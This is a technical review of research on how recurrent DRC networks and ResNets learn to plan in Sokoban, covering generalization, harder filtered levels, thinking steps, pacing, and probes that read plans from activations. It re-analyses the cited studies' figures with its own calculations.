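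The generalization gap, which is the success rate on training levels minus the success rate on new ones, measures overfitting. After training on 10,000 levels, the gap was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 points for DRC(1,1). DRC(3,3) overfitted less even though it is the larger network and so has more room to memorise.

Networks trained on 1,000 levels also solved fewer of their own training levels. In supervised learning, a smaller training set is usually easier to fit, but a reinforcement learner learns to finish a level only if it sometimes gets close enough to the solution to collect the rewards. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large collection provides a natural curriculum, where success on easier levels teaches the agent enough to make progress on harder ones. A set of 1,000 levels has fewer of these intermediate steps.

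They also trained both DRCs to copy an expert player's moves, which removes the need to discover solutions by trial and error. Both made similar numbers of errors on small training sets, but DRC(3,3) again did better on new levels. So its advantage doesn't come only from finding more rewards during training.

No ResNet went through the limited-level test, so the results don't show whether the DRC or the ResNet needs fewer levels. They do support the narrower claim that a DRC can generalize from a fairly small collection of levels. Both networks in the test carry a state between moves, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of memory. DRC(1,1) has fewer layers, fewer passes and far less computation per move, and any of these might explain its 33.5 points. That figure isn't a reliable forecast for the ResNet, which is larger than both networks.

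Training a ResNet on the same 10,000 levels would settle the question. A first check that needs less compute would be to run FAR.AI's released ResNet on some of the 900,000 levels it trained on and compare its success rate with the 97.9% it achieved on new levels. This would show whether overfitting contributes to its remaining failures, but not how well it would perform after training on a small set of levels.

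### Boxworld, MiniPacman and other tasks

To test whether Sokoban just happens to suit the DRC, Guez and colleagues trained both kinds of network on two other games. They kept the training settings from Sokoban and used the best ResNet architecture they found for each game.

In Boxworld, the agent collects coloured keys and opens boxes of the matching colour to get more keys, until it reaches the target. Each key works only once, so opening the wrong box can leave the agent stuck, as a bad push can in Sokoban. After 200 million steps, the DRC solved about 80% of levels and the best ResNet about 50%. A network designed to reason about relations between objects solved fewer than 10% by then, though it can learn the game well given enough time.

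On Boxworld, DRC(3,3) has 3.6 million parameters and the ResNet has 3.8 million. The ResNet's printed count is correct for the architecture described, unlike the one for Sokoban. DRC(3,3) solved nearly 100% of levels after a billion steps, and several methods ended with near-perfect performance. The Boxworld results support the claim that the DRC learns faster, but not the claim that other networks can't eventually match it.

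MiniPacman gives less precise evidence. The DRC learned faster than the ResNets and reached a higher score. A player who eats all the food continues on a new board, so scores do not cluster near a maximum as success rates do. But DRC(3,3) had 5.1 million parameters here and the ResNet had 2.5 million, so size could explain part of the difference. The ghosts also move partly at random, which limits how far ahead it is useful to plan.

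In a third game, the agent only has to walk around obstacles on a 32 by 32 grid. The DRC reached the goal in 30% of levels after a million steps and 99% after 10 million, compared with 3% and 90% for a plain feedforward convolutional network that was similar in size and amount of computation. A value iteration network, which has a built-in route-finding procedure, reached 80% after a million steps and finished at 97%, but the same kind of network ended at 56% on Sokoban. A fast start can therefore come from a structure that fits the task, and the DRC may get some of that advantage in all these games because its state is laid out like the board.

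The more recent *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a ResNet with a recurrent unit that applies its weights repeatedly, on tasks that include simulated manipulation problems and a group named boxpick. On the boxpick tasks, the recurrent unit has 500,000 parameters and the ResNet, at the same effective depth, has 3 million. The recurrent unit reached higher final performance on every training task and needed less play in most cases. The comparison separates the amount of computation from the number of parameters but does not test the value of a state carried between moves, so it supports the reuse of weights more directly than it supports memory.

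## How each network does on harder levels

The medium and hard levels separate the trained networks much more clearly than the unfiltered levels do. They are not a neutral test, though, because Guez and colleagues built them from levels that their own networks, including a DRC(3,3), failed.

### How DeepMind chose the levels

All the levels come from the same random generator, and the unfiltered ones are its output with duplicates removed. To select the medium levels, Guez and colleagues ran their memoryless DRC(1,1), whose state they reset at every step, on newly generated levels and kept only those it failed in all ten attempts.

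The hard levels went through a second filter. The team trained a DRC(3,3) on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved around 85%. They then gave it ten attempts at each level of a new medium set and kept the first 3,332 that it never solved. Neither this network, which has memory, nor the memoryless one used in the first filter solved any of the hard levels.

The reset network solved about 95% of unfiltered levels. If it had a 5% chance of failing each attempt at any level, it would fail ten times in a row on about one level in ten trillion. DeepMind collected 500,000 levels that the network had failed ten times in a row, so its failures must be concentrated on particular levels that it fails nearly every time.

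Levels like these can make up at most about 5% of the unfiltered set, or the reset network would have failed more often than it did. FAR.AI's results suggest an even lower share. After 2 billion steps, their DRC(3,3) failed 23.4% of medium levels but 0.7% of unfiltered ones. If 5% of unfiltered levels were like the medium ones, it would have failed about 1.2% of the unfiltered set on those levels alone. A share of 3% or less fits better, although this estimate depends on seven failed levels.

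The filters used to choose the hard levels are also likely to make FAR.AI's DRC(3,3) look worse than it is. A network would do terribly on a set made from its own failures, even if it did well on other levels that were just as difficult. A second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, probably shares some of the same weaknesses.

The medium levels might do the same to the ResNet, which also has no memory. The resemblance is weaker here, because the reset DRC(1,1) has a single ConvLSTM layer between its encoder and its output stage, while the ResNet has 27 convolutions. It is hard to say how large either bias is.

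### Results on medium and hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained both networks only on unfiltered levels and used a set of 50,000 medium levels to test them. The last two columns are calculated from their results:

| Environment steps | ResNet solved | DRC(3,3) solved | Gap in points | ResNet failures per DRC failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 18.6% | 47.9% | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| 500 million | 39.7% | 66.6% | 26.9 | 1.8 |
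| 1 billion | 50.0% | 70.4% | 20.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 billion | 59.4% | 76.6% | 17.2 | 1.7 |

The DRC solved more medium levels after 500 million steps than the ResNet did after 2 billion. The gap in percentage points shrank throughout training, but the ratio of their failure rates stayed nearly the same. The ResNet was still improving at the end. It gained 9.4 points over the second billion steps, while the DRC gained 6.2.

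The ResNet's delay behind the DRC is about as long as on unfiltered levels. By linear interpolation, the ResNet needs about 900 million steps to reach the 47.9% that the DRC reaches after 100 million, or nine times as many. The DRC reaches the ResNet's final 59.4% after about 350 million steps, and the ResNet needs nearly six times as many. On unfiltered levels, these ratios were about ten and four.

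DRC(3,3) solves 42.8% of the hard levels and the ResNet solves 26.2%, according to the first version of the FAR.AI paper, from July 2024. The DRC leads even though DeepMind selected these levels to be difficult for a DRC(3,3), so its advantage on difficult levels can't come entirely from how the medium set was filtered.

Some of the DRC's remaining failures are surprisingly simple. Taufeeque and colleagues show a medium level in which the network tries to put two boxes on the same target. Either box could sensibly go there, but the network alternates indefinitely, pushing one onto the target and then taking it off to make way for the other. The researchers compare this with Sussman's anomaly, a classic problem for planners that pursue one subgoal at a time and undo one to achieve the next. They say that such cases are rare and that the network usually handles conflicts between boxes.

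### Is the ResNet especially weak on harder levels?

The ResNet could be behind on medium and hard levels for two reasons. It might lack an ability that difficult levels require, such as working out a long sequence of pushes. Or it might play worse at every difficulty because it learns more slowly. The first explanation would support the idea that memory is important for planning in particular, while the second would leave the cause of the gap unknown.

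FAR.AI's web summary seems to favour the first. Taufeeque and colleagues write there that the DRC outperformed the ResNet "especially on complex puzzles". That is true of the gap in percentage points between the trained networks, but other ways of comparing them give a different answer:

| Level set | ResNet solved | DRC(3,3) solved | Gap in points | ResNet failures per DRC failure | Ratio of odds |
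|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 97.9% | 99.3% | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Medium | 59.4% | 76.6% | 17.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Hard | 26.2% | 42.8% | 16.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The gap in percentage points can't be large when both networks solve nearly every level, and the ratio of their failure rates can't be large on hard levels, where both fail often. A ratio of odds is less affected by either limit. A network's odds are the number of levels it solves for each one it fails. On medium levels the DRC solves 76.6% and fails 23.4%, so its odds are about 3.3. The ResNet's are about 1.5, and dividing the DRC's odds by the ResNet's gives the 2.2 in the table. By this measure, the DRC's advantage is no larger on hard levels than on medium ones.

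The DRC's advantage looks larger on unfiltered levels, but there the DRC failed only 7 of 1,000 test levels and the ResNet 21. With so few failures, the true ratio of their failure rates could be anywhere from a little over one to about seven. The filters may also have distorted the ratios for the other two sets, raising the DRC's advantage on medium levels and lowering it on hard ones. Levels chosen without using either network might therefore show an advantage that grows with difficulty.

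Another approach is to compare the networks at points in training where they are equally good on unfiltered levels. If the ResNet has a special weakness, it should then do worse on medium levels. FAR.AI's figures contain two such pairs:

| Unfiltered levels solved | ResNet, medium solved | DRC(3,3), medium solved |
|---|---|---|
| 95.4% | 50.0% (after 1 billion steps) | 47.9% (after 100 million) |
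| 97.9% | 59.4% (after 2 billion steps) | 66.6% (after 500 million) |

The ResNet is 2.1 points ahead in one pair, and the DRC is 7.2 points ahead in the other. The average scores on medium levels are split the same way, so they don't show which network does better.

The medium success rates are fairly precise because the medium set is large. The main uncertainty is how well the pairs match. Each unfiltered rate comes from 1,000 levels, so two networks that both fail 21 of them could easily have true failure rates a percentage point apart. In this range, each extra point of unfiltered success goes with about 4 more points of medium success for the ResNet and more than 7 for the DRC. A mismatch of half a point would be enough to produce the ResNet's small lead, and a mismatch of one or two points would produce the DRC's larger one.

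If medium-type levels are 3% of the unfiltered set, a 7-point difference in success rate on medium levels changes unfiltered success by only 0.2 points, which is two levels in the whole test. So an unfiltered test of this size can't detect a moderate weakness on difficult levels.

The pairs also come from one selected training run of each network, and in the second pair only the ResNet had finished its learning-rate schedule. The second pair is only weak evidence that the ResNet falls behind on harder levels once both networks play well.

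Taufeeque and colleagues also plot success on medium levels against success on unfiltered and hard levels, using saved versions of each network from different points in training. They conclude that ResNets and DRCs with comparable results on easier sets perform similarly on harder sets. The plots are better evidence against a special weakness than the two pairs are, because they cover a much wider range of skill.

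However, the plot is least informative about strong players. As the DRC's success on unfiltered levels rises from 95.4% to 99.3%, its success on medium levels rises by nearly 29 points. The curve is almost vertical there, so a difference like the one in the second pair would be hard to see. The comparison of medium with hard levels avoids this problem because neither network is near 100% on either set, and the trends are similar there too.

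DRC(1,1) is a slight exception in the plot, with consistently worse results even though it has memory. If the exception is real, weakness on harder levels may have more to do with how little DRC(1,1) computes for each move than with whether a network carries a state between moves. But DRC(1,1) is also the network whose learning curve FAR.AI could not reproduce, so the exception might only reflect a problem in training.

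This evidence suggests that most of the ResNet's deficit on harder levels reflects weaker play overall. There may also be a further weakness that appears only among strong agents. Researchers could now look for it without training new networks, because the *learned-planner* repository contains saved checkpoints of the DRC(3,3), DRC(1,1) and ResNet. Testing these on tens of thousands of unfiltered levels instead of 1,000 would let researchers match checkpoints much more closely.

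It would also help to measure difficulty without using either network. Taufeeque and colleagues have released the shortest solutions their search program found, so one could group levels by solution length and compare matched checkpoints in each group. If the ResNet did as well as the DRC on levels with short solutions but worse on those with long ones, that would be evidence of a real weakness in planning ahead.

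### Training on medium levels

Networks trained on unfiltered levels get little practice on difficult ones, so their results on medium levels don't show how well they could learn to play those levels. Guez and colleagues also trained two DRCs on the 450,000 medium training levels. After a billion steps, DRC(3,3) solved 91.5% of new medium levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94%.

FAR.AI's DRC(3,3) solved 70.4% of medium levels after training for a billion steps on unfiltered levels. Training on medium levels therefore seems to remove about 70% of the failures. In FAR.AI's study, replacing the ResNet with the DRC at the same point in training removes about 40%. The first reduction comes from comparing networks across two studies and is only approximate, but the choice of training levels appears to matter at least as much as the network.

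The DRC(3,3) trained on unfiltered levels fails about three in ten medium levels, but the same architecture can learn to solve most of those, so its failures come largely from the levels it was trained on rather than from a limit on what it can compute. The same could be true of the ResNet, but the DeepMind study gives no results for a ResNet trained on medium levels.

Training a ResNet on medium levels for several billion steps would help explain why it does worse than the DRC. If it levelled off far below the DRC's 91.5%, it would be reasonable to think the network can't do something these levels require. If it slowly approached that figure, slow learning would seem the more likely explanation.

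DRC(9,1) and DRC(3,3) both make nine layer updates per move, but DRC(9,1) has different weights for each update, so its recurrent core is three times as large. On the harder levels, it learned more slowly at first and then overtook DRC(3,3). On unfiltered levels, the two finished about equal. The extra weights seem to help only when the levels are difficult enough and training is long enough.

Guez and colleagues then tested the DRC(9,1) on the hard levels. It solved 80%, the best result they report for a network playing without search. That is nearly twice the 42.8% that FAR.AI's DRC(3,3) solved, although the two networks differ in size and in the levels they were trained on. A DRC can therefore solve most of the hard levels, even though a DRC(3,3) had failed each of them ten times.

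### Comparison with a tree search

The remaining 20% of hard levels can be solved. Guez and colleagues also tried Levin Tree Search, which simulates sequences of moves to find one that solves the level. It uses a trained policy as a guide to explore the more promising sequences first. With a DRC(1,1) as the guide, it solved 94% of the hard levels.

The search took 10 hours, roughly twelve times as long as DRC(9,1), which took less than 48 minutes. If both times cover all 3,332 levels, the search took about 11 seconds per level and DRC(9,1) took less than one. The search failed on about 200 levels, compared with about 670 for DRC(9,1), even though it used a smaller network.

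The two methods had different information, though. The search needs a simulator that gives the result of every move, so it can abandon a bad push and try another before acting in the real game. The DRC has no simulator and can't take back a push. Its 80% is therefore quite impressive, but a more thorough method could still do much better. The result doesn't show how the DRC compares with the ResNet, because the test didn't include a ResNet, either alone or as a guide for the search.

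### More boxes

Levels can also be harder because they contain something the network never met in training. The DRCs had trained on levels with four boxes, and Guez and colleagues tested them on boards of the same size with up to seven. (Larger boards are a separate matter, since the networks' dense layers only accept boards of the size they trained on.)

When the number of boxes rose from four to seven, the share of levels DRC(3,3) solved fell by 3.5 percentage points but stayed above 90%. DRC(1,1)'s share fell by 18.5 points, to below 80%. An earlier agent, which planned with a learned model of the game, had dropped 34 points in the same kind of test.

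Some loss is unavoidable, because a level only counts as solved when every box is on a target. Suppose each box were a separate puzzle and the network solved 99% of four-box levels. It would then succeed with about 99.75% of boxes and solve about 98.3% of seven-box levels, a loss of 0.7 points. The rest of DRC(3,3)'s loss probably occurs because the boxes get in each other's way and the network has more to do within the same 120 steps. A loss of only 3.5 points suggests that the network learned a method that isn't specific to four boxes.

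As in the test with few training levels, memory can't explain the difference between the two DRCs, because both have it. No ResNet was tested on these levels either, and its result is hard to predict because it resembles DRC(3,3) in computation per move but has no memory. FAR.AI's trained ResNet accepts any 10 by 10 board with any number of boxes, so the test would only require a set of seven-box levels.

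## What extra computation before moving adds

Guez and colleagues expected a planner to play better when it has more time to compute before it moves. Researchers can test this on a trained DRC without changing its weights, but they can't test it on a ResNet, so the results mostly show how much the DRC gains from extra computation.

### Built-in ticks and thinking steps

One way to give a DRC more computation is to train it with more ticks per move, for example as DRC(1,9) instead of DRC(1,1). This produces a different network, because training fits the weights to that number of ticks.

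The experimenter can also add thinking steps to a trained agent, usually at the start of a level. With one thinking step, DRC(3,3) runs six ticks before its first move. It still differs from a DRC(3,6), which would run six ticks before every move and would have been trained that way.

Thinking steps are the better test of whether a network has learned a procedure that keeps improving its answer. Training doesn't directly reward the network for improving its state over 20 extra ticks on an unchanged board. In FAR.AI's version of the game, the agent can't choose to stand still, so it rarely sees the same image twice in a row. The network could easily have learned a state that stops changing after a few ticks, or one that becomes meaningless.

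A ResNet can't use thinking steps because, by design, it always computes the same move probabilities and value from the same image. To give it more computation, one has to train a deeper network or add a search procedure.

Walking in a circle doesn't help a ResNet either. When it returns to its starting square with no box moved, it gives each move the same probability as before. If it always took the most probable move, it would walk the same circle until time ran out.

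### How much thinking steps help

Guez and colleagues tested five trained networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, holding the agent in place for up to ten steps at the start. The extra steps raised the success rate of the DRCs, which had trained on unfiltered levels, by about 5 percentage points.

An ordinary LSTM, whose state is a flat row of 200 numbers instead of a grid, did not improve with extra thinking steps. It keeps updating its memory during those steps, so carrying a state forward is evidently not enough to benefit from them. However, flat LSTMs were much weaker at Sokoban in general. Even the larger version, with three layers and three ticks, solved only 74% of unfiltered levels after a billion training steps. The smaller one in this test may not have learned a procedure that benefits from more steps.

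FAR.AI repeated the test on all 50,000 medium validation levels. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024), the first version of the FAR.AI paper, describes a method in which the network receives the opening image several times, advancing its state, before it plays normally. DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% of the levels without thinking steps and 81.3% with six, a gain of 4.7 points. More steps brought no further improvement, and Taufeeque and colleagues report a slight drop beyond 16.

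The gain is too large to be chance, given the number of levels tested. It comes from one selected network, but DeepMind's five networks gained about the same amount. Six thinking steps add only a fifth to the computation on a 30-move level, and the improvement they bring is about three quarters as large as the 6.2-point gain from this DRC's second billion training steps.

The DRC beats the ResNet even without thinking steps, so they can't explain why it does better. On medium levels, it leads by 17.2 points with no thinking steps and by 21.9 with six. Time to compute could still account for much of the original lead, because the DRC carries its state from move to move and so already uses the time it spends walking around. The test only measures what it gains from more time before the first move.

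DRC(1,1) shows that a network can benefit from extra computation and still play worse than another. Taufeeque and colleagues find that thinking steps also help this network, by a similar amount, but it solves fewer medium levels than the ResNet in FAR.AI's runs, which did not match DeepMind's for DRC(1,1).

The 4.7 points are a net figure, and they hide a good deal of movement in both directions. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared the outcome on each level with and without six thinking steps:

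| Outcome with six thinking steps | Share of medium levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.87% |
| No longer solved | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, higher score | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, same score | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, lower score | 5.26% |
| Solved neither time | 16.50% |

With thinking steps, the DRC solves about 29% of the levels it would otherwise fail and fails about 3% of those it would otherwise solve. If the agent sampled its moves in this test, as it does in training, some levels would switch between solved and failed even across identical runs. Both figures would then be somewhat too high, but the net gain would be unaffected.

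On half of all levels, extra computation before moving leaves the result exactly the same. On most levels, the DRC seems to have found a good enough solution by the time it needs one, and more ticks don't change it.

### What the agent does differently

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the DRC sometimes finds a greedy solution for a few boxes and carries it out immediately, which can make the rest of the level unsolvable. To check this, they measured when each box first reached a target. Six thinking steps made the agent place every box earlier across all levels, but on the levels it solved only with thinking steps, it placed the first three boxes later. Taufeeque and colleagues estimate that without thinking steps, the agent placed the first box on these levels about four steps too early.

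This fits the idea of greedy early pushes. The agent also placed the fourth box earlier on the rescued levels, but this is much weaker evidence. Every attempt without thinking steps failed on these levels, and the average leaves out boxes that never reached a target. The fourth-box average without thinking steps must therefore come from the few failed attempts in which all four boxes reached a target at some point, but never all at once.

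One of FAR.AI's examples shows how a single early push can lose a level. The level has boxes A, B, C and D, with targets a, b, c and d. Without thinking steps, the DRC starts with C, which it moves a single square rightwards. Only afterwards does it return for A and put that box on its target, and by then B can no longer reach b. It still places C and D, then mostly stays still until time runs out. After six thinking steps, it pushes A to a first, which leaves room to push B to b, and it solves the level. The two attempts differ in their first push, so the agent had only a few steps of play to discover the problem.

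In another example, thinking makes the solution longer. Without thinking, the DRC pushes C part of the way, places A and B, and then finishes C and D on its way back down. After thinking, it places B first and has to walk back to A before continuing with C and D. Both solutions work, but the walk from B to A wastes steps. The researchers chose these examples from the first ten levels of each kind, so they may not be typical.

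Training may leave the agent hasty because, as Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out, each step loses points, so it might be best on average to solve most levels quickly and fail a few. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the agent places one box every ten steps and finishes at step 40. With FAR.AI's penalty of 0.1 per step and discount factor of 0.97, the attempt is worth about 2.6 points at the start. It would be worth about 1.6 if the agent waited six steps first, and about −1.6 if it placed three boxes and never finished.

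Turning a failure into a success by waiting would therefore gain about 3 points, and waiting on a level that the agent would solve anyway would lose about 1. But the agent solves about 74% of medium levels with or without waiting, and waiting turns failure into success on only 7%. Always waiting six steps would lose more points than it gained, unless it also made the solutions much shorter. Most of the loss comes from discounting, so the result would be similar with the smaller penalty given in the DeepMind paper. Waiting every time would be even worse on the unfiltered levels used for training, because the agent almost never fails on them by the end of training.

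The game is paused during thinking steps in these tests, so the agent isn't penalized for them. In ordinary play, time counts against the agent, so it should stop to think only on levels it would probably fail otherwise.

### Which levels benefit

Taufeeque and colleagues grouped the medium levels by the smallest number of thinking steps the DRC needed to solve them. For levels that needed more thinking steps, the shortest solution was longer on average. This is what one would expect if the DRC uses the extra steps to plan, since a longer solution has more pushes to work out and more chances for the agent to block itself. For DRC(1,1), the levels that needed more thinking steps did not have longer solutions. It seems to use the extra steps to fix mistakes on levels with solutions of similar length.

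FAR.AI also compared the number of thinking steps with the number of positions that A\*, a conventional search program, has to expand, which is another measure of a level's difficulty. A\* explores positions in order of the estimated length of a solution through them. It estimates the remaining distance by adding up how far each box is from its nearest target, ignoring walls and other boxes.

This measure had only a weak and noisy relation to the number of thinking steps the DRC needed. Taufeeque and colleagues take this, with low confidence, as a sign that the DRC doesn't run an explicit search. It is not strong evidence, because a level could be hard for A\* and easy for the DRC, or the reverse, even if both were searching. A\* expands many positions when its distance estimate is misleading, and the DRC may judge positions completely differently.

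### How the effect changes during training

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested saved versions of the DRC from different points in training. They measured the gain from thinking as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. Most of the gain appears within the first 70 million environment steps, less than 4% of the full run. It grows slightly until about 200 million steps, then stays roughly constant on hard levels and slowly shrinks on medium ones.

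To look more closely at early training, Bush and colleagues saved their DRC after every million steps of training for the first 50 million and tested each version on 1,000 medium levels, with and without five held steps. How much a version gained from the held steps correlated strongly with how well a linear probe could read a plan from its activations. But almost everything about a network improves in this part of training, so the two could improve together without one causing the other.

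The DRC learns to use extra ticks early in training, before it can play especially well. After 100 million steps, FAR.AI's DRC solves less than half of the medium levels.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the gain on medium levels later declines because the network comes to find these levels easier and also learns to take time for itself when it needs it. A simpler reason may also contribute, since a gain measured in percentage points can shrink just because fewer failures remain. At the end of training, six thinking steps reduce the number of failed medium levels by about a fifth. The same proportional reduction after 100 million training steps, when the DRC failed 52% of these levels, would have been a gain of about 10 points. This effect would be much smaller on hard levels, where the finished network still fails more than half the time.

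### Pacing

On some levels, the DRC walks around and returns to where it started without touching a box, which suggests that it may be using the extra moves to gain computation time. In one of FAR.AI's examples, it goes up and down the board and repeats part of its route before it pushes a box, then solves the level. When given six thinking steps before its first move, it walks straight to the first box and plays the same solution.

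Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing, and define a cycle as any series of steps that returns the game to its starting state. They found 13,702 separate cycles on the 50,000 medium levels, so most levels contain none. The majority start within the first five steps. A cycle lowers the score without making progress on the board, so one would expect training to remove it unless it had some benefit. The researchers argue that the benefit is extra computation, since the network runs three ticks for every step.

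Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removes about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps, or about 60% for DRC(1,1). Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also waited until the agent was about to begin a cycle and replaced the cycle with the same number of thinking steps. In 87% of cases the agent did not start a cycle straight afterwards, and in 82% it started none for as many further steps as the original cycle lasted. On at least 60% of levels, it then passed through exactly the same positions for at least 30 steps as it would have after walking the cycle. The extra computation is apparently enough in most cases without the walking.

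These experiments show that the agent stops pacing when it has had time to compute, but not that it paces in order to get that time. A network that has not yet settled on a plan might wander because it rates several moves about equally, and thinking steps would stop that too.

The researchers also looked at the plans themselves, using a probe that reads from the activations which way the agent will push each box. They compared steps inside cycles with steps outside them at the same point in other attempts. On hard levels, the results were:

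| | During cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the plan at the start (F1 score) | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Gain in F1 score per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Squares added to the plan per step | 2.03 | 1.37 |

On medium levels, plans improved by 1.40 points per step during cycles and by 0.84 in the table's other column. Taufeeque and colleagues take the faster improvement as evidence that the agent uses cycles to develop its plan. The table's first row weakens this argument because it shows that plans are much worse at the start of cycles, so they have more room to improve. In both columns, each step closes about 2% of the gap to a perfect score. The network seems to compute at its normal rate during a cycle but start from a worse plan.

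The low starting score still shows that the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, which is when extra time should help most. But it would also tend to wander then if it were merely undecided.

### Is pacing a learned use of time?

The best evidence on this comes from retraining agents with a no-op, an action that leaves the agent where it is. The researchers trained new DRC(3,3) networks for 800 million steps with a penalty of 0.1 for each move and between 0.05 and 0.1 for each no-op. As the no-op penalty fell, the agents used the action more often. The total number of steps spent in cycles, including no-ops, stayed roughly the same or fell slightly, so the agents were replacing moves in cycles with no-ops.

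This is difficult to explain if pacing is a leftover that training failed to remove. An agent that gained nothing from delay would do better not to delay, since even the no-op with the smallest penalty loses points and postpones every later reward. Instead, the agents still delayed after training, but they did much of it with the action that had the smaller penalty. They didn't pause more overall when the penalty for pausing was halved, which makes sense because most of the reward lost to a delay comes from discounting, and the penalty doesn't affect that.

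Success on medium levels fell from 70% to 60% across these networks. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the performance as similar, but the drop is about twice the gain from six thinking steps. Each setting had only three training runs, and a weaker network might delay for other reasons. Some walking remained even when standing still carried a smaller penalty than moving, so some of it is probably accidental.

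It is also unclear how far the cycles are "deliberate", as the researchers call them. They trained a linear probe to predict from the network's state whether the agent was in a cycle. It reached an F1 score of 31%, compared with 13% for a rule that always answers yes. The network doesn't seem to clearly represent that it is pausing, at least not in a form that a linear probe can find. Training could have produced a simpler habit, in which a poor plan makes the network less likely to push a box and more likely to step somewhere harmless. That would still be a learned use of time, because training would reinforce the habit for improving results, but it wouldn't require anything like a decision to stop and think.

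The evidence that the DRC benefits from pacing is fairly good, and the no-op experiment makes it likely that training maintains the habit because of this benefit. A more direct test would remove the computation done during a cycle and keep everything else the same. Whenever the agent began a cycle, the experimenter could restore its state from before the cycle and make it play the move it would have chosen afterwards. If the agent then made more mistakes, the ticks in the cycle must have helped with more than that one move.

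The two kinds of network also differ in pacing. A DRC can give up a few points to do more computation on the levels that need it, while a ResNet does the same amount on every move, however hard the position is.

### Larger levels

If extra ticks simply extended the DRC's plan, enough of them should solve almost any level. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on levels larger than the 10 by 10 training boards. They kept the ConvLSTM layers, which accept boards of any size, and replaced the output stage, including its dense layer. In its place, linear probes predict the next move for each square from the top layer's activations, and a small formula combines the predictions into one choice.

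The new output stage is only an approximation, and its choices were 77.9% accurate on medium levels. Even so, the modified network solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10 squares in both directions, and 221 of 486 that fitted within the original size. These levels come from collections that people designed for human players, and some have more than four boxes. The agent had 1,000 steps for large levels instead of 120.

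The researchers then added between 2 and 128 thinking steps, doubling the number each time. They say that most collections benefited from only two to four steps, but their results by collection are a little more mixed. Of the 17 collections in which the network solved at least one level, it did best with four thinking steps or fewer in 12, including six where it did best with none. It did best with 16 steps in three collections, 64 in one and 128 in one. The gains were between one and five levels per collection, so some of these best settings may be due to chance.

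Extra thinking steps have an even less regular effect on individual levels. The network solves one level only with 32 or more thinking steps. Another, from the XSokoban collection, needs 128 steps, or 384 ticks before the first move, which is more ticks than the network makes in an entire attempt at a training level. The network solves a third level with up to 16 thinking steps but fails with 32 or more.

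The network can sometimes make progress over hundreds of ticks, far beyond anything in its training, but it can also lose a solution it had already found. This may explain why the average stops improving after a few steps. Training shaped the network's state for boards that keep changing as the agent moves, and gave the network little reward for keeping a finished plan through a long wait.

The clearest limit appears on a set of artificial levels where the agent must push boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. The route zigzags up and down and is easy to see, but it gets longer as the board grows. The network solves every version up to 15 by 15, which has five lanes. At 16 by 16 and above, it fails with any number of thinking steps, pushing boxes through some of the lanes but not finding the rest of the route.

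More time doesn't help here, so a shortage of time can't be the whole problem. The network may be unable to hold or extend a route beyond a certain length, however many ticks it runs for. The replacement output stage could also be the cause, since it learned to combine predictions on 10 by 10 boards and a long route gives it many chances to choose wrongly. Reading the plan directly from the ConvLSTM layers on a 16 by 16 board would help separate these explanations. If the layers contained the whole route, the output stage would be the more likely cause.

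## Plans found inside both networks

Extra ticks help the DRC solve more levels, but a higher success rate doesn't show what the network computes during them. Researchers have therefore searched the activations of trained networks for plans, meaning sequences of future moves that can be read before the agent makes them. They found good evidence of plans in the DRC and weaker evidence in two different ResNets.

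### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. use nearly the same method. They label each square of the board with the direction (up, down, left or right) in which the agent will next push a box off it, or with "never" if the agent won't do so again before the level ends. They let the agent finish the level, then label each earlier board according to what the agent went on to do. Because the labels describe the agent's behaviour, a plan can match them perfectly and still fail to solve the level.

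They then train a linear probe to predict the label of a square from the network's activations there. If $g$ is the list of activations, the probe computes a score for each answer $k$,

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g,$$

and predicts the answer with the highest score. The smallest Cambridge probe reads 32 numbers from one layer's cell state, so with five answers it has only 160 weights. A probe this small can't solve Sokoban levels itself. If it predicts pushes many moves ahead, the network must have done most of the work.

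As a check, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and it did far worse. They also tried probes that read a 3 by 3 patch of squares. The larger patch helped a lot on the raw board but very little on the activations, so the network seems to store each square's part of the plan at that square.

Most squares never see another push, and a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. Both studies therefore report F1 scores instead of plain accuracy. Precision $P$ is the share of predicted pushes that happen, recall $R$ is the share of actual pushes that the probe predicts, and

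$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A probe that made no false predictions but found only half the pushes would score 67%.

A network might contain information about its future moves without using it. To test this, the researchers change the activations so that the probe predicts a different push, and then see whether the agent does what the new prediction says. Bush and colleagues simply add the vector $w_k$ for the answer they want. Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest change that raises the score to a chosen level $\alpha$,

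$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and $p$ is the probe's vector for the new direction. They also set the scores of the other answers to zero. If $\alpha$ is too low, the old plan survives, and if it is too high, the agent starts to move at random.

### Plans in the DRC

FAR.AI's probe for box pushes uses 192 numbers at each square, which are the cell states and outputs of all three layers. On the hard levels it has an F1 score of 86.4%, and it correctly predicts at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happen. A similar probe for the agent's own steps scores 72.3%.

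Changing the box plan at the square where a box stood made the agent push the box in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the change often had no effect when the new push would leave the box stuck. They therefore also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, which gave a best-case figure of 82.5%.

The rise from 49.3% success for single attempts to 82.5% for the best of three isn't evidence that the network resists harmful pushes, though it may well resist them. Three independent attempts, each with a 49.3% chance of working, would produce at least one success 87% of the time. For the probe of the agent's steps, where single attempts worked 7.1% of the time, the same calculation gives 19.8%, and the measured best case was 20.7%.

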